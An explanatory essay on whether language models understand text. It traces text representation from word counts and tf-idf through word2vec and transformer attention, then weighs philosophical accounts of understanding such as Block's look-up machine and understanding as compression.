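# Do language models understand text? Word counting, learned meaning and common sense

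## How computers represent text: word counts, learned vectors and context

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, usually the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. They can also write software and do well in professional exams. People disagree about whether they understand any of the text they process. Some think the models have learned something about what words mean and about the world that texts describe, while others think they only track, on an enormous scale, which words tend to occur together.

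Experts disagree deeply about whether language models understand text. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the debate, Millière and Buckner (2026) observe that one researcher may regard a system as genuinely intelligent while another regards the same system as a fluent pattern-matcher, and that the field has no agreed way to settle the matter. The question is much older than computers. In the seventeenth century, Descartes wrote that no machine could arrange words to give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said in its presence.

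Computers work on numbers, so any program that processes text must first turn the text into numbers. The method matters because if two texts receive the same numbers, the rest of the program processes them identically. Early programs counted words. Later ones gave each word a list of numbers learned from its neighbours in a large collection of text. Today's models compute a new list each time a word appears, depending on the words around it.

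### Counting words

A bag of words is a representation of a text that records how often each word occurs and discards the order. To build one, fix a vocabulary and write down the count of each word in it. For a vocabulary of four words, two short sentences come out like this:

| | bit | dog | man | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dog bit the man | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| the man bit the dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

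A vector is a list of numbers, and both sentences have the same one, (1, 1, 1, 2). Any later stage of the program receives the same input in both cases and must give the same output, so it cannot recover who bit whom.

Raw counts have another, more practical defect: they give most weight to words like "the", which occur everywhere and reveal little about any particular text. The usual correction is tf-idf, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. In its basic form the weight of a word in a document is

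tf × log(N / df)

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, N is the number of documents in the collection, and df is the number of documents that contain the word. Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents, all of which contain "the" and ten of which contain "dog". With logarithms to base 10, "the" gets the weight 2 × log 1 = 0 in either sentence above, and "dog" gets 1 × log 100 = 2. This is a great help in searching a library. It does nothing for word order, since the weight depends only on counts, and the two sentences still have identical vectors.

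Counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, restores some of the word order. The two-word runs in "the dog bit the man" are "the dog", "dog bit", "bit the" and "the man". Those in "the man bit the dog" are "the man", "man bit", "bit the" and "the dog". The sentences share three of their four runs and differ only in "dog bit" and "man bit". Early working language models also used n-grams, estimating the probability of the next word from how often it had followed the same few words in a body of text.

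But the number of possible word sequences grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10^50 possible sequences of ten words, a figure that Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, takes from early work on neural language models. N-gram models therefore typically use a context of about three words, which is too short for many grammatical dependencies. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because of "keys", four places back, but the three words just before the verb, "to the cabinet", suggest a singular. Chomsky raised a related objection in 1957. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal are both nonsense, and only the first is grammatical, but a statistical model of that era could treat them as equally remote from English.

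Even so, word counts do some jobs very well. An article that contains "goalkeeper", "penalty" and "midfield" is about football whatever order the words come in, and a review full of "dreary" and "tedious" is probably negative. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) recount that systems given only a bag of words have repeatedly rivalled systems sensitive to syntax, which surprised the researchers involved. The paper also finds, which helps explain these results, that in English text of several genres the words of a sentence can rarely be rearranged into another sentence that carries substantially different information. For example, the only sensible sentence to make from "ate", "child", "soup", "the" and "the" is "the child ate the soup". The example above is unusual because dogs and men can both bite. Whitammer and colleagues use a scared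 mouse and a hungry cat, either of which might be chasing the other.

Word order can matter for sentiment too. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have opposite meanings but contain the same words, so a word counter can't tell them apart. Such cases are rare enough in ordinary reviews that a word counter can still score well overall. A high score on a test of topic or sentiment is therefore weak evidence that a system represents who did what to whom.

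### Meaning from neighbouring words

Word counts treat every word as unrelated to every other. "The hound nipped the fellow" shares only the word "the" with "the dog bit the man", so comparing their counts reveals little similarity. A remedy came from the distributional hypothesis in linguistics, which holds that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. In their standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) trace the idea to the linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s. Harris noticed that near-synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear in the same contexts, and proposed that the difference in meaning between two words corresponds roughly to the difference between their contexts.

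Readers use the same clue. Someone who has never met the word "ongchoi" but reads that it is delicious sautéed with garlic, that it goes well over rice, and that its leaves suit salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy vegetable like spinach. (It is, and one English name for it is water spinach.)

A program can do something similar by counting. For every word in the vocabulary, it records how often each other word occurs within, say, four places to the left or right. These are some counts that Jurafsky and Martin give from Wikipedia:

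| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is now a vector for a word. The standard measure of similarity between two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which for counts runs from 0 (no shared neighbours) to 1 (neighbours in the same proportions). Using only these five columns, and no definition of a fruit, the program calculates a cosine of 0.97 for "cherry" and "strawberry", above 0.99 for "digital" and "information", and 0.02 for "cherry" and "digital".

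Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, tested on a large scale how much vocabulary knowledge such statistics contain. A puzzle about children prompted the study. A typical American seventh grader learns 10 to 15 new word meanings a day, mostly through reading, but studies of reading suggest that the paragraphs she reads in a day should teach her fewer than three. Landauer and Dumais proposed that she learns the rest indirectly, because text about other words also helps narrow down a given word's meaning.

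Latent semantic analysis starts from a table with a row for each word and a column for each paragraph, where each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the paragraph. The program replaces each count with its logarithm and divides by a measure of how evenly the word is spread over all paragraphs, so that words found everywhere count for less. Singular value decomposition, a technique from linear algebra, then reduces the table so that a few hundred numbers, for instance 300, represent each word.

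The inference happens when the table is compressed into fewer dimensions, which Landauer and Dumais explain with a story about houses. Jack estimates from a hilltop that house A is 5 units from B and 5 from C, and that B and C are 8 apart. He then mentions that all three stand on one straight road. The longest distance must therefore equal the sum of the other two, so Jill, who has only what Jack told her, can improve his estimates to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Using fewer dimensions makes each distance depend on the others. The same thing happens with words, on a much larger scale. "Gears" and "brakes" may seldom share a paragraph, but both occur with "cars", so the compressed table can place them near each other.

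Landauer and Dumais tested the result on a standard multiple-choice synonym test. The model improved with each paragraph of text at roughly the same rate as schoolchildren, and most of its gains came from indirect inference of the gears-and-brakes kind. Landauer and Dumais offer a cautious interpretation, that usage statistics contain a substantial part of the information a vocabulary test requires, and a bolder one, that people learn by a similar mechanism. The test supports the cautious interpretation much better, because two learners can reach the same score at the same pace in different ways. The model's input, a table of words against paragraphs, also contains no word order, so a system that cannot distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog" can still do well at synonyms.

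In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published word2vec, which replaced the table with a guessing task. The program slides a window over the text and collects pairs consisting of a word w and a neighbouring word c. Every word has a vector, and every neighbour has one too. Multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives their dot product, written w · c, and the program converts this into a probability that the pair is a real one from the text:

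σ(w · c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · c))

Training adjusts the vectors to raise this probability for real pairs and lower it for fake ones. For each real pair, the program makes k fake pairs by joining w to neighbours drawn at random according to their frequency. The resulting vectors are called embeddings. Each is a short list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that is learned from data and represents a word. Embeddings work well in many applications.

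Because word2vec learns by prediction, it looked like a departure from counting. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), showed that the two are closely related. Write N(w,c) for the number of times the pair occurs, N(w) and N(c) for the number of pairs containing each word in its role, D for the number of all pairs, and x for w · c. For a single pair, training maximises

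N(w,c) · log σ(x) + k · (N(w) · N(c) / D) · log σ(−x)

The left-hand term reflects how often the pair really occurs, and the right-hand term how often it will come up by chance among the fakes. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero and solving gives e^x = N(w,c) · D / (N(w) · N(c) · k). Taking logarithms,

w · c = PMI(w,c) − log k

Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which linguists had long computed directly from counts, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the two. Suppose a million pairs include 1,000 with "dog" as the word, 500 with "barked" as the neighbour, and 50 with both. If the words were independent, we would expect only 0.5 pairs with both, so the ratio is 100 and the PMI is 4.6 in natural logarithms. With k = 5, training pushes the dot product of the two vectors towards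 4.6 − ln 5, or about 3.0. Word2vec therefore finds two sets of short vectors whose dot products approximate a large table of PMI values, minus a constant.

The equation is exact only when the vectors are long enough for every product to take its best value independently. Real word2vec vectors are much shorter than that, so they only approximate it, and the approximation is closer for frequent pairs than for rare ones. When Levy and Goldberg trained several methods on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, vectors taken straight from a version of the counting table did slightly better than word2vec on two tests of word similarity and on one of two tests of analogy (man is to woman as king is to what?). Word2vec did better on the other analogy test. So how the counts are compressed makes some difference, but both methods start from the same information about which words occur near each other. "It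 only tracks co-occurrence" and "it captures something about word meaning" are therefore compatible descriptions, and both are true of word2vec.

These embeddings give each word one vector regardless of context, so "play" has the same vector in "the children play" and "theatrical play". They also don't restore the order of words in a sentence. The simplest way to get a vector for a sentence is to add up the vectors of its words, and the sum is the same whatever order the words are in.

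### Attention and context

A contextual representation is an embedding of a word that changes with the words around it. Most current language models are based on the transformer, a neural network design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. The transformer builds contextual representations using a mechanism called attention.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the need for context with the sentences "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. A useful vector for "it" therefore has to include information from other words in the sentence, sometimes distant ones.

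A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a starting embedding for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention computes three new vectors from the current vector of every token i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Each comes from multiplying the token's vector by a table of numbers fixed in training. The rest is a weighted average:

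score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

weight(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / (sum of e^score(i, m) over all tokens m)

output(i) = sum of weight(i, j) × vⱼ over all tokens j

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The middle line, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

A toy case shows how this separates two senses of "bank". Let every vector have two entries, and let the left one stand for water and the right one for money. Say that "bank" starts as (1, 1), "pond" as (2, 0), "loan" as (0, 2) and "the" as (0, 0). To keep the arithmetic short, let query, key and value all equal the starting vector. Now take the words "pond", "the" and "bank" from a sentence about a walk, and compute the output for "bank":

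- The dot products of "bank" with "pond", "the" and "bank" are 2, 0 and 2. Dividing by √2 gives scores of 1.41, 0 and 1.41.
- The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.446, 0.108 and 0.446.
- The weighted average is 0.446 × (2, 0) + 0.108 × (0, 0) + 0.446 × (1, 1), or about (1.34, 0.45).

Replacing "pond" with "loan" changes the result to (0.45, 1.34). The word starts with the same vector in both sentences, but it ends up on the water side with "pond" and on the money side with "loan".

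In a real model, training sets all the numbers, and nobody labels an entry "water". Vaswani's original model used 512 numbers for each token. Each layer ran eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel so that different heads could pick up different relations between words. Each head's queries and keys had 64 numbers. The model adds the output of attention to the token's existing vector. A small network then processes each token's vector separately, so information passes between tokens only during attention. The next layer repeats these steps, and current models have dozens of layers.

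### Where word order comes from

None of the formulas above includes a word's position in the sentence. Swapping "pond" and "the" in the toy case only reorders the terms of a sum, so the total stays the same.

This holds for the entire network. Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Position Information in Transformers*, give a short proof for transformers whose attention is bidirectional, meaning that every token draws on all the others, before and after it. Stack the starting vectors as the rows of a matrix X, and let P be any reordering of the rows. Reordering the input reorders the rows and the columns of the table of scores in the same way. The softmax works on one row at a time, so the weights follow suit. When the weights multiply the values, which now stand in the new order too, the two reorderings cancel inside the sum, and each token receives exactly the output it had before, at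 its new place. All other operations treat tokens one by one. Writing T for the transformer,

T(PX) = P · T(X)

*On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the argument to every layer by induction. Reordering a layer's input only reorders its output, and that output is the next layer's input.

A transformer without positions gives "dog" the same vector after the last layer in both sentences about the dog and the man. The same is true of "man", so the vectors don't show who bit whom. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes such a transformer as treating a sequence as a multi-set, a set in which elements may repeat, which is the same thing as a bag. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) draws the same connection and names the bag of words as the kind of representation that fails because it ignores word order. The transformer resembles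 a bag of words only in losing order, though, and could still use "pond" to settle the sense of "bank", which plain counts do not do.

Designers have two common ways to restore word order, both described in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025). One is masking, which is used in the models behind chatbots, which generate text from left to right. Each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, because the network sets the weights for later ones to zero. Masking alone is enough to make word order affect the vectors. In "the dog bit the man", the vector for "dog" draws on "the" and "dog", while in "the man bit the dog" it draws on all five words. A full stop after either sentence follows the same five words, so its vector is still the same in both after one layer. In the next layer, it draws on vectors for "dog" and "man" that already differ between the two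 sentences, so its own vector can differ too.

The other way is to give the model each word's position directly. In the simplest scheme, the model learns a vector for each position and adds it to the word embedding at the start, so "dog" in second place and "dog" in fifth place enter the network as different vectors. Dufter and colleagues show that the attention scores then include terms that compare words with positions and positions with positions, as well as words with words. Many models instead encode relative position, the distance between two tokens. In "Suddenly, the cat chased the dog", adding "suddenly" shifts every other word along, but "cat" still comes before "dog" by the same distance, which is what matters for the meaning. By 2021, Dufter and colleagues had more than 30 schemes to compare.

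Modern language models therefore have access to word order. To test whether a trained model actually uses it, experimenters have shuffled the words in its input.

### From predicting words to answering questions

Training determines what a transformer represents, within the limits set by its design. A new model's numbers are random. Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most text. It adjusts the numbers through a single task, predicting the next token. The model multiplies the final vector of the last token by a large matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your". To generate text, a program picks a token according to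 these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again.

The penalty during pretraining is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "all", a probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of 0.82, while a probability of 0.08 gives a penalty of 2.53. An algorithm then slightly adjusts every number in the network to reduce the penalty. Jurafsky and Martin compare the process to a guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and hears the right answer after each mistake. Present-day models are trained on trillions to tens of trillions of tokens, and the largest have trillions of adjustable numbers.

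Different kinds of knowledge help a model predict the next word. After "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", knowing how often "flowers" appears near those names would help a lot. Completing "The room wasn't just big, it was" requires knowing which words describe a greater size than "big". Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires either arithmetic or memory of the phrase.

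Predicting the next word sometimes requires knowing the order of the preceding words, which a bag of words discards. For example, "The dog bit the man. The one with the wound was the" should continue with "man", but if "dog" and "man" are exchanged, it should continue with "dog". The two prompts contain the same words. If they are equally common, a predictor that ignores word order can do no better than give "dog" and "man" a probability of one half each, for a loss of 0.69. A predictor that tracks who bit whom can bring the loss close to zero. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for representing word order, and the roles it marks, wherever they affect what comes next. We cannot infer from this example how often they do in ordinary text, or how well models respond to that reward.

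Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text but is a poor assistant. When given the request "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences", an early base model produced another request, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable continuation, since such requests often appear in lists. Developers correct this behavior through further training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages.

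Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on a collection of tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with good responses, and the model learns to follow instructions in general, not only those in the collection. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person or another model judges which response is better, and training makes that response more probable and the other less probable. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses problems whose answers a program can check, especially in mathematics. For example, a problem might ask how many cups of seed a man needs if he feeds the birds half a cup every morning and every afternoon in December, January and February. The model writes out its steps, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct answer, 90.

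Researchers disagree about how much these later stages matter to whether models understand text. Schüle argued in 2024 that alignment mainly controls a model's output and leaves its representation of language largely unchanged from pretraining. Millière and Buckner cite later training as one reason to reject what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. Schüle had in mind the techniques of his time, which used human feedback to adjust the tone and content of answers, and his claim is plausible for those. It is harder to extend to reinforcement learning on checkable problems, where the model produces its own attempts and the reward depends on whether the answer is right. The model can therefore learn from reasoning that appears nowhere in its training text.

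## What "understanding a text" could mean

Whether this kind of training can produce understanding depends partly on what understanding is. Consider a story of four sentences:

> Nora left her father's birthday cake on the kitchen table and went out for candles. When her brother came home, the plate was empty and the dog was under the sofa. He drove to the bakery. An hour later Nora lit the candles and wondered why the icing had turned pink.

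Most readers gather that the dog ate the cake, that the brother bought another one and kept quiet about it, and that Nora thinks it is the same cake. The text never mentions eating, buying or a second cake. Readers fill in the missing events from what they know about dogs, bakeries and families.

Two people may agree that a machine answered every question about the cake correctly and still disagree about whether it understood the story. One may think that understanding a story only means answering questions about it correctly, while the other may think that a machine could do so without understanding anything.

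### Two programs that predict a fall

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for such disagreements. They put every claim into the form "system S understands target T" and ask people to specify S and T. In "Do language models understand language?", S could be transformers in general, one trained model, that model with access to the internet, or the model together with a person who coaches it through a problem. T could be the meanings of words, English grammar or a particular story, and a system might understand one of these without the others.

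Understanding itself could also mean several things. On a model-based account, it consists in what a system has inside, such as the right representations or method of calculation. On an ability-based account, it consists in what the system can do. Some people add a requirement about causal history, that the system must have acquired its models or abilities through suitable contact with the thing it understands. Others also require subjective experience, holding, for instance, that nobody fully understands grief without having felt it.

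Chen and colleagues compare the accounts using two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP has a table of measured falls and returns the matching entry. EQUATION calculates

d = ½ × g × t²

where d is the distance in metres, t is the time in seconds, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 on Earth. The formula ignores air resistance, which affected the measurements in the table. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right, and EQUATION only 76%.

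An imaginary Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, because test performance is at least part of understanding. Dr Decode thinks EQUATION understands them better, because it contains the relation between time and distance, in which doubling the time quadruples the fall. For Dr Decode, the score is only indirect evidence of understanding, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. A mouthful of hot tea can produce the same reading without raising the body's temperature to a fever. The two scientists agree on every fact about the programs, so running the test again won't settle their dispute.

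A model-based account favours EQUATION, as Dr Decode does. An ability-based account can go either way, depending on which abilities matter. The test score favours LOOK-UP, but if the table lists only whole seconds, it has no entry for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. To handle the Moon, where g is about 1.6, EQUATION needs one new number and LOOK-UP needs a new set of measurements. People who test AI systems usually care about new cases, so in practice an ability-based account tends to favour EQUATION too.

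The two programs are harder to compare if understanding depends on a program's history. Each entry in the table comes from a real fall, so LOOK-UP might have some understanding of those particular falls, though hardly of gravity. The example leaves open where EQUATION came from, but its formula fits the world so well that measurements probably shaped it at some point. Requiring experience doesn't separate the programs, since presumably neither feels anything.

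A LOOK-UP for Nora's story would be a list of questions with their answers. It could score 100% on a test drawn from the list but fail on a question outside it, such as what Nora would have thought if the new cake had looked like the old one. Anyone who judges understanding by ability therefore has to decide which questions to ask. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) includes this choice in its definition, so different questions, acceptable answers and required explanations give different standards of understanding.

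### A table of every conversation

LOOK-UP fails on new questions because its table is short. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a table with an answer to every question. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores the list. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C. It can continue this way for an hour on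 any subject, including Nora's cake.

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its answers belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Block therefore holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a thesis he calls psychologism. He would still count Martians as intelligent if their minds worked quite differently from ours, because he excludes only certain kinds of process. He admits that he can't say exactly what "richness" of processing his machine lacks.

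One objection is that the table would be too large to build. Block estimates that there are roughly 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. That reply works against a definition, but it is much less help in judging a real machine, which is too small to store a table of whole conversations. If a real machine gives good answers on unlimited topics, that is evidence that it uses some other process, even if the answers don't constitute understanding.

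Another objection is that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, makes this argument. One difference in behaviour is that the machine can't discuss anything that happened after its programmers finished it. Block answers that an intelligent person who had spent 25 years on a desert island couldn't either.

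### Why current models are not such tables

Some critics describe language models as look-up tables with an element of chance. A true look-up table can only return what somebody has put into it. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that a multiplication table ending at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

Language models constantly receive new inputs. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^15 sensible twenty-word sentences, but tens of trillions of training tokens can hold only about 10^12 sentences of that length. There are far more possible sequences of two or three sentences than any training text could cover, so a table of the training texts would have no entry for most of what users type.

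A model also could not store all its training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) trained hundreds of transformers with up to 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and found that the models could memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models memorised their data until this capacity was full, then began to generalise. If the same figure held for larger models, one with a trillion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens could store about a third of a bit per token. Storing ordinary text exactly takes two or three bits per token, even when a good model's predictions are used to compress it. Models can still memorise some passages word for word, but not most.

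However, some current models do contain look-up tables. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one design. At each position in the text, the model uses a fixed formula to convert the last two or three tokens into row numbers in a huge table of learned vectors. Giving every sequence its own row would take too much space, so different sequences sometimes share one. The model then compares the retrieved vector with its current representation of the context and reduces the vector's influence if the two don't fit.

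Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, switched off the tables in three such models. These are the scores, out of 100, with the table and without it:

| | Little-known facts | Reading comprehension | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.2 → 20.9 | 93.9 → 89.1 | 96.4 → 95.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3 → 26.6 | 93.9 → 91.9 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
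| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 26.6 → 11.8 | 85.7 → 25.9 | 90.8 → 13.0 |

The DeepSeek and Qwen models lost many facts but could still read and calculate. LongCat collapsed, but it had learned to work with the table and was not retrained after losing it. Its collapse therefore shows that the rest of the network depends on the table, not that the table solves maths problems. Cheng and colleagues tested the division of labour between the table and the rest of the network more directly. They fixed a model's size and computation per token, and varied the share of its idle parameters (those not used for a given token) that went into the table. Predictions were best when the table held about a fifth to a quarter of them. When it held too many, the model lacked the computation it needed for tasks that depend on context.

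A defender of the table view could say that models look things up approximately. Yetman gives the example of a translation program that indexes words by their pairs of adjacent letters. It has learned that "kitten" is "chaton" in French. When it meets the new word "kitty", it matches the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" and outputs "chaton" again. Yetman replies that the stored letter pairs represent features of the input, so approximate look-up is one way of using representations, not an alternative to it. This seems right, but it leaves open the more interesting question of whether the representations capture meaning. "Kitchen" also shares three pairs with "kitten" ("ki", "it" and "en"), so the same program could translate it as "chaton" too. The program has generalised from spelling without representing anything about cats.

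### Competence and performance

Even if understanding is an ability, a test only samples that ability. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker is able to do, from performance, what she does on a given occasion. Most English speakers can't follow "The mouse the cat the dog chased scared squeaked", although it only repeats the construction in "The mouse the cat scared squeaked". The usual explanation is that they know the grammar but run out of working memory.

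Language models can fail for similarly incidental reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model that can't answer in the format a test requires but still assigns a higher probability to the correct completion. So, as *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues, a failure is evidence that a model lacks a competence only if there is no equally good explanation on which the model has it.

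Psychologists use stories like Nora's to test whether children understand that someone can hold a false belief. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe how GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, handled one in which a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model correctly predicted that the person would expect chocolate. But it made the same prediction when the bag was transparent, which in 2023 looked like a sign that it didn't track beliefs at all. Other researchers later found that models avoided many of these errors when told explicitly that people can see what is inside a transparent bag, so some of the errors came from failing to infer this rather than from failing to track beliefs.

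Performance can also exceed competence. In one test of reasoning, a system had to choose which of two statements fitted an argument, such as "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, a language model from 2018, did nearly as well as people. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped predict the right choice, and when they rewrote the test to remove this clue, BERT did no better than guessing. It had used a shortcut, a superficial cue that lets a system answer correctly without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

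*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that the distinction doesn't apply to language models. According to the paper, limits on memory and time obscure people's competence, but nothing suggests that a model would handle nested sentences differently with more of either. This argument is less convincing for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because doing so gives them the equivalent of extra time and scratch paper and improves their results on logic problems.

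However, people could excuse any failure by claiming that the model has a hidden competence. Anyone who claims this should identify what obstacle hid the competence and show that performance recovers without it, as it often did with the transparent bag.

### Concepts, connections and compression

If abilities are mostly evidence, they may be evidence that a reader has certain concepts. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) say that human understanding rests on concepts, which they describe as mental models of categories, situations and events that include knowledge of causes. A reader who has the concepts in Nora's story knows that dogs eat unattended food, that eating removes it from the plate, and that people who are out of the house don't see what happens inside. Knowing only that "dog" and "cake" sometimes occur in the same paragraph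 isn't enough. Mitchell and Krakauer compare this kind of understanding to the progress of astronomy from Ptolemy's epicycles to Newton's gravity, which explained the planets' motion with a compact causal theory.

In 2022 Mitchell and Krakauer thought that language models showed only "limited sparks" of the abilities that such concepts support, including reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. The models they were judging are now several generations old. They also left open whether statistical correlations on a huge scale could serve the same purpose as concepts, or even amount to a new, nonhuman form of understanding. Researchers were split at the time. In a 2022 survey of 480 people in the field, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell still declines to equate the systems with human minds. In Quanta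 Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" and argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring its cognition.

An account based only on inner models counts too much as understanding, because a system might contain a model that doesn't affect its behavior. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. We would hesitate to say that she understands the law. It seems that the inner model has to guide what the system does, so the account has to include abilities too.

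Many philosophers describe understanding as a grasp of connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with knowledge, which can be easy and isolated. Someone can know that it is raining by opening her eyes, without knowing what causes rain or when it will stop. A child may know from an adult that faulty wiring caused a fire, but be unable to explain how. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei 2026) uses this case to separate knowing from understanding, and adds that understanding comes in degrees. A simple story about gravity may be enough for a child to count as understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun, but not for an astrophysics student.

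"Grasping" a connection is a metaphor, and the philosopher James Woodward has proposed replacing it with the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. In Nora's story, if she had taken the dog with her, her brother would have had no reason to drive to the bakery. If she had come home first, she would have found the empty plate. If the bakery had sold an identical cake, she would have noticed nothing. A reader who gets these answers right has worked out which events depend on which. Block's table could include the answers too, so answering such questions can't be the whole of understanding. But people can invent them endlessly, and they are a much harder test than a fixed list for a system of realistic size.

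In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), Wilkenfeld proposes that understanding something means having a short, accurate representation of it from which you can generate the information you need. He noticed that his logic students, just after cramming for an exam, could probably recite more facts about logic than he could. A fellow student of his had memorised an entire proof and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step, whereas Wilkenfeld remembers a few principles and reconstructs the proof. Similarly, someone could learn Nora's story by heart without following it. A reader who follows it need only remember that "the dog ate the cake and the brother secretly replaced it" to work out most of the rest. EQUATION also fits the account well, since one line replaces a table of any length.

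Compression alone isn't enough for understanding, though, since a file-compression program can shorten the story without any idea of what happened to the cake. Wilkenfeld replies that he is describing understanding in persons, who could make little use of that sort of compression. This is reasonable for people but doesn't help much with machines, where the dispute is over what kind of compression they do. Yetman notes that the best possible predictor of a text is also its best possible compressor, so pretraining pushes models to compress. They could be compressing facts about dogs and cakes, regularities in how people write about them, or some of both.

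Some things also seem too simple to compress. When Wilkenfeld tells his six-year-old daughter that he is late because a meeting ran long, he grants that she has some understanding of why. But his wife, who has sat through meetings, understands it better because she can work out much more from the same sentence. *Compressing Graphs* combines the two ideas by treating what a person understands as a network of connections that they can store in a shorter form.

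Accuracy is a problem for all these accounts. EQUATION's formula is strictly false wherever there is air, which is why it scored below LOOK-UP. Physicists use such simplifications all the time and seem to understand more because of them. Some philosophers conclude that understanding needn't be true in every detail, while others reply that only the true part of a simplification explains anything.

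### Experience and history

A reader who has never panicked over a ruined birthday may miss something about the brother's drive to the bakery. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of tickling, a word that a language model can use without ever having had the sensation. Experience may plausibly be required for understanding feelings and for empathy, but it matters less for most of Nora's story, which is about what happened and who knew about it. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure experience in a machine, and people's feeling of having understood is a poor guide to whether they have. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may be a way to acquire the right inner model, in which case understanding would consist of having the model, however it was acquired.

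Under the requirement about history, understanding could depend on something that no test and no inspection of the system as it is now could detect. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions. Another Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same state. If it understands only the Alex it has met, that is because of its history alone. Some will take this as a reason to drop the requirement. Others will reply that names work the same way, since "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because of a chain of speakers that leads back to him, whatever is in the speaker's head.

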